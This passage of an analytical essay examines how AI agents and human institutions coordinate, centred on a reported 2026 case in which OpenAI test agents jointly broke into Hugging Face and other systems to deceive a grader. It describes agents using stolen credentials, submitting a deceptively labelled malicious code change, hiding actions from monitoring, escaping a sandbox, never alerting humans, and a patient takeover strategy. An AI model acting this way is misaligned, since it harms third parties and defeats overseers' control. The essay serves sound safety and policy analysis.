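The agents shared information much more freely than rival companies or governments usually do. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. METR didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work. Some tried risky experiments on their own systems so the rest could learn from the results. One agent volunteered to test a way of forcing a reset and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the test.

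Other volunteers hesitated. One promised to disable its own target program, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds", and the volunteer seems to have agreed. Many volunteers thought they were giving up little because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by looking at the calculated flag.

The agents held no votes and had no overall leader, but they developed ways of making decisions. The newer agent that had received the notes became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents could also announce a plan and let others veto it. One asked whether it should use a hijacked email account to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first dropped the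 idea.

The system often worked badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Other agents overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. In Collins's terms, a combination of agents had acquired some of the procedures of a collective within five days.

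Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. They included all eleven agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The attack died down, but on 13 July the remaining agents still gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store.

The conditions were unusually favourable to acting together. METR found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks, and a general way to deceive the grader would have helped them all. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. The case is therefore strong evidence that copies of closely related models can combine when they share an interest, but weak evidence that AIs from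 competing developers would do so, or that AIs would combine to overthrow humanity. METR also left much of the reading to AI agents and warns that they may have made the coordination seem more impressive than it was.

### The agents that stayed out

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but the figures suggest that few of them refused. METR doesn't report what the 500 were doing, but it does report that 533 agents were active on the message board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90 per cent of these agents joined, so at most 53 did not. At least 447 of the 500 were therefore outside that group, and many of them may have stopped running before the attack or arrived after most of it was over.

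METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR may have missed other refusals, since it examined some of the ethical reasoning only in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone outside. Others posted their concerns on the message board.

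If 1,200 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a crime, the chance that nobody would report it is about 1 in 170,000. The agents' silence therefore probably reflects dispositions that the copies shared and the lack of an obvious person to tell, rather than luck. Shared dispositions could also help humanity. Detection is a best-shot task, so if a developer could train a model to report such plots even occasionally, a plot involving hundreds of its copies would be hard to keep secret.

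### Groups that did worse when members could talk

Experiments with smaller groups have had more mixed results. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Nakamura and colleagues, who gave AI agents a shared goal that required cooperation. When the agents could communicate privately, some pursued conflicting goals and the group performed worse, even though nobody had told them to collude. Agents that privately discussed colluding did not always do it.

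Two features of the message board may explain the contrast. Any agent that found the board could read nearly everything on it, so it was a poor place for a few agents to plot against the rest. The agents were also looking for methods that everyone could use at once, which gave them little to fight over. AIs dividing up scarce computing power after a victory would have much more reason to fight.

In another study that Großmann summarizes, Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter the group's decision, even with the same models and prompts. Anthropic has written that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", so an AI that is better at reasoning may still need practice or suitable procedures to work well with others. The agents in OpenAI's test invented such procedures within days, which suggests that this obstacle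 may not last long.

### How divided AIs could still win

Conquerors can succeed without being united. Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and still took Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Pizarro's brother had Pizarro's former partner, Diego de Almagro, executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro three years later. Spanish rule survived both deaths. A war between two groups of AIs could likewise leave people able to choose which group ruled them but unable to govern themselves.

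Karnofsky's reply to the balance-of-power objection therefore doesn't depend on a grand alliance of AIs. Rival AIs protect people only if some of them defend human interests, or if their rivalry prevents any of them from taking what people need. Two AIs could fight over the same power stations and still agree to cut off the people who use the electricity.

Humanity could also lose control without any AI planning it. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how companies and governments might use AIs to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits or reported crime, until the measures no longer reflected what people cared about and nobody could correct the system. Sienicki and Sienicki add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that if essential institutions rely on the same models, their failures may be correlated. A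 hundred hospitals whose software shares one fault could all fail on the same day, even if their AIs never communicated.

Groups can also behave worse than their members would alone. In another study that Großmann summarizes, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organizations of several such models met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann cautions that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, the studies suggest that looking for a conspiracy would miss some of the danger, because AIs might cause harm together without any secret agreement.

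### Humans and AIs on both sides

A real conflict would probably have people and AIs on both sides. A group of AIs that feared a rival group might look for human allies and offer them protection. Like the Tlaxcalans, those allies might have good reason to accept, especially if the rival seemed worse. People resisting both groups would rely on their own AIs to guard networks and check software. Karnofsky warns that these helpers might be coordinating with the attackers, and people could then struggle to use their servers and robots when they most needed them.

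METR's investigation was a small example of such an arrangement, since it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which other copies of the model had taken part. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, though they weren't confident they would have caught it. But it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An AI can therefore weaken a defence without changing sides, by treating its opponents' rules as legitimate.

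The loyalty of AIs that serve humans would depend first on what their training had led them to want, and good behaviour under supervision is limited evidence of that. It would also depend on how closely they resembled the attackers. Investigators could use a model from another developer, which would be less likely to share the attackers' dispositions, though similar training methods may produce similar faults.

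The offers from each side would matter too. An AI with goals of its own might prefer a modest reward from people to a larger one promised by another AI, because once that AI had won, it would have no more need to keep its word to AI helpers than to human ones. The helper would have less to fear if the winner were a copy of itself that wanted the same outcome.

Some AIs may go along with an attack without being committed to it. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, but continued, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". It might have stopped if its instructions had allowed it to declare the task impossible, or if it had known how to reach a person who would answer.

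## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into or misused outside systems without being asked to. The known damage was small and people could still switch the agents off, so companies and governments could practise a joint response while mistakes would do little harm. They pass the three tests of collective agency if they shared what they knew, made a decision together and acted on it.

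### Who told whom, and how soon

Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack, disclosing on 16 July that intruders had broken into its systems. OpenAI had the evidence on its own machines but did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

Once OpenAI knew about the attack, the information spread effectively. METR published what it found in the agents' transcripts. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, draws on METR's report in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and argues that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

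Other disclosures took much longer. In June, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In late September, OpenAI said that agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, some had found developer keys that gave access to Education Department data but retrieved only public information. The evaluation company Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into one of the department's sites. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

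By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. In a similar case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

An organization affected by an AI incident may see only some odd traffic, while the developer has the logs that explain it. Everyone else therefore depends on the developer to check the logs and disclose what it finds, but the developer has reason to wait because disclosure can bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

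Outside inspectors can reduce this dependence. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

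People can also hold useful knowledge without recognizing its value. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew then that the flaw was a security risk, and the developers had not released a new version. As a result, an attacker could have exploited the flaw for months.

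The response to a discovery by Anthropic was quicker. On 30 November the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group. Three days after the disclosure, the White House said that it and the leading AI companies agreed that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The discovery was easier to disclose than a break-in because it showed off the abilities of Anthropic's models and didn't suggest that the company had been careless.

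Governments have begun to rely less on goodwill. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In the United States, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), it is considering mandatory reporting, and Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason.

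The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Chinese text keeps the term "AI". But before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described setting up the channel as an aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

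### Agreement in words

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and its allies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

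That was a remarkable agreement among rivals, but they agreed only on a direction. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company does but leaves the company to decide how fast to go.

A collective slowdown could also be illegal. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American specialists feared it could count as an unlawful agreement between competitors. By 21 September, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) was reporting a lawsuit that accused the four companies of making such an agreement. Amodei had conceded that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but agreements between rivals to do so are legally suspect. The law therefore discourages the kind of joint decision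 that would make the companies a single agent on this issue.

The government then offered an agreement of its own. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it, each company promises four layers of oversight:

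- internal controls that track whether models stay aligned and within permitted systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and no procedure for the signatories to jointly declare a model dangerous or tell a fellow signatory to stop. If Google's auditor and OpenAI's auditor reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of system, each board could follow its own auditor and both companies would have kept their promises.

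On 30 November, several companies called for further measures. Their proposals all involve limits, but they differ on what to limit and who should impose the limits.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board review | Each company |
| Amodei's second essay | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | The US government, which could block training or release |
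| Altman and Greg Brockman, for OpenAI | Limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold | Not settled, but the limits would be shared |
| Pact urged by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and endorsed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis | Humans must always control AI | Governments worldwide |

The companies would have to bargain over these large differences, as Fearon's theory predicts. A waiting period would delay every new model by a known amount, while a limit on how far AI may surpass people might not slow development until a company came near it. The limit would also require an agreed way to measure intelligence above the human level.

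David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, rejected Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. Audits and evaluators cost about the same however many customers a company has, so a large company can absorb the expense but a firm that makes small custom models can't. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly warned against using safety to build an anti-competitive "moat". The objection has force because Amodei's company would be among those best able to pay. Lawmakers could address much of it by applying the rules only above a certain level of capability, but safety advocates fear this would exempt small models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

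Trump did not want to legislate in any case. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, ordered in June, for the government to examine advanced models before release. The Super Intelligence Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report is due at the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after the force was created. As of early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

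### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Official talks on AI between the two governments lapsed in 2024 and resumed only in May 2026, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In September the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent said it would cover how to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

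Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. An oral understanding has some value between two leaders who meet often, but it gives officers in either army nothing to follow, and the leaders' successors might never hear of it.

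*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Amodei recommends both coordinating on safety and maintaining export controls. The two policies can coexist, just as Cold War rivals cooperated against smallpox. But each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

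How much this matters depends on whether a slowdown in one country is enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reads Amodei as implying that domestic measures could make the risks very small. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects it to take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. If he is right, even a fully united American industry would still need China's cooperation.

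### Pauses by one company at a time

In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic removed from its policy a pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell short. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down later that year.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, the first to pause, had halted work on frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI announced a second pause in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, but expects to need more pauses.

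Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving dozens of engineers, and then more than 100 other employees, to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

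Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only the company knew when training was due to begin and only the company will judge when it is ready. The author believes Anthropic did delay something, because its stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the company still released new Claude models in September and November.

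By the second test, these pauses count as separate decisions, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training while their rivals continued. The pauses show that a company will accept some disadvantage for safety by itself, at least for a few weeks. That willingness helps with tasks in which contributions add up, such as repairing security flaws, but much less with a weakest-link task such as refraining from building a dangerous system.

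Amodei thinks competition can spread good conduct without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also speeds up the race by staying near the front, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. The recruiting effect is also likely to be weakest for slowing down, the practice that matters most here, since many ambitious engineers would rather join a company that isn't doing so.

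The first real check on whether the accord's signatories keep their commitments comes at the turn of the year. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. None of these commitments limits how fast a company can train its models.

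The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, fine them, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company can't avoid such an order by pointing to what its rivals are doing. But the Commission's authority covers only the European market, so a company could comply and still continue training the same model in Texas.

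### Do the companies want to slow down?

There are two explanations for why so much agreement has produced so little joint action, and they call for different remedies.

Many people worried about AI think the developers want restraint but can't trust one another. Amodei's essays fit this view. He warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This is roughly a stag hunt, a situation in which each party is willing to cooperate if it is confident the others will too. Evaluators inside each company would give developers that confidence, and a law would give them more.

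According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days. He is prepared to wait four to six times as long if his competitors have to wait too, which is a rough measure of how much that assurance matters.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks this picture explains almost nothing. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that too many people in AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better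 chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier.

Karnofsky also imagines that everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stays away from developing it. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. So a cautious company that keeps racing isn't betraying partners who would otherwise have stopped. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, and he has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, a co-founder. That is a reason to check his claim about other people's motives, but it doesn't make the claim false.

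Karnofsky thinks that the only way to be highly confident of safety is for everyone to have to follow the same rules. If the first explanation is right, such rules would mostly reassure companies that already want them, but if he is right, governments would have to impose them on companies that don't. Suppose that five companies could build a dangerous system and that each has an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting a joint pause. Even if inspectors removed every doubt about cheating, the chance that all five would join would be only about 33 per cent unless a law required them to.

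The events of 2026 count somewhat against Karnofsky's view of the companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not publicly asked for a slower pace when he spoke, but the leaders of all three backed one in September 2026. Public support is easy to give, though, when a slowdown seems unlikely. Tech Trenches makes this point about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". A company that privately wants to race can safely sign such a pledge if it expects a rival to refuse. Only the last company to sign reveals much about what it wants, because its signature would bring the pause into force.

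A company that carries on while another pauses reveals surprisingly little. In a stag hunt, a party that wants restraint still holds back until it expects everyone to join, so it behaves just like a party that wants to race. Other observations would separate the two explanations better:

| Observation | If they want restraint but lack trust | If many don't want to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Congress considers a law that binds every developer | Companies lobby for it, even its costly parts | They praise it in public and weaken it in private |
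| The government exempts safety agreements from competition law | Companies soon agree on limits | They find new obstacles |
| Evaluators confirm that all rivals have slowed | Companies slow further | Some speed up to use the opening |
| Internal documents become public | Leaders write that they fear falling behind | Leaders write that the danger is exaggerated or worth it |

The last kind of evidence may appear before the others. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several leading AI companies to compel documents and testimony from executives, and the lawsuit over the alleged slowdown could produce more. The Axios column cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If their leaders overrule them only because of competitors,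 that supports the first explanation.

Each explanation could also be true of a different party. Anthropic may want a slowdown it can trust, while the White House may not want one at all. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and Trump's resistance as obstacles, and an agreement among companies would remove only some of them.

Lifland's proposal for China would test the two explanations in relations between states. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would give up some research progress by pausing, so Beijing could learn more from the pause than from a speech. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because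 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts that this is a danger if talks fail, but thinks it is worth finding out whether they would.

### Plans for an AI that nobody controls

Most of the measures taken in 2026 would help prevent or report an AI's escape. People have done less to plan what many countries would do together after an AI had spread beyond its developers' reach. RAND, an American research organization, examined this problem in 2025.

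Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* considers three drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world. Governments could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They could also shut down the internet, or release specialized software, possibly AI itself, to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer found none of these options promising, and all could do grave harm.

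The options also require very different amounts of unity. One nuclear power could set off a pulse alone, but other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war. One company could release hunting software, but that would be a second AI that is hard to recall. Shutting down the internet, which sounds like the least violent option, would be the hardest for a divided world to carry out. The internet has no central switch, so many governments and network operators would have to act together, and any part that stayed connected could keep the AI running.

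RAND also tested these decisions in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players took the roles of the president's senior national-security advisers while AI agents outside human control launched cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The response players wanted depended heavily on whom they blamed. That finding looks more serious after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI took more than a week to recognize the agents as its own. A government that spent a week suspecting a foreign enemy might retaliate against a country whose help it needed. All the players represented the US government, so the exercise shows how American officials might reason but provides little evidence about whether other countries would join them.

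A third study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe, covers the earlier stages of an emergency. It recommends that governments and companies agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control, how to detect it, and who should alert whom. Without a common definition, one company might treat an agent copying itself to an outside server as an emergency, while another might log it as a fault.

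Government plans mostly extend existing cybersecurity arrangements. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to federal playbooks for cyber incidents. Clayton's force wants a process that lets companies and agencies identify harms and coordinate their responses. These plans would help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where someone could identify the agents' owner and tell it to stop them, but they offer less guidance for a system that no longer has an owner able to stop it.

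How companies and governments behaved in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would behave in such an emergency, and it could make cooperation seem either more or less likely than it is. People may cooperate far better when the danger is plain. A company that kept training after the Hugging Face attack faced no obvious disaster, only an uncertain addition to an uncertain risk. Barrett and Dannenberg's players broke their pledges under the same conditions. An AI openly attacking power grids would remove much of that doubt, and officials who spent months arguing about audits might agree on a shutdown within hours.

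Companies and governments had several advantages in 2026 that they might not have again. They had weeks to investigate. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. As far as anyone knows, no agent offered a government a private deal or tried to turn one investigator against another. The agents were mainly trying to pass a test, and the traces they left led back to their owner.

A more patient system might never give such warnings. Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted control could be to do nothing suspicious, be as helpful as possible, and wait until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Companies and governments would then have no series of small incidents to learn from.

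A drill would be better evidence of how governments would respond in an emergency than either the accord or the pauses. The US and Chinese governments could send a false alarm through their incident channel without telling the officials on duty, and time how long it took to reach someone with the authority to shut down a data centre. They could then repeat it with a forged message telling each side that the other had caused the incident.
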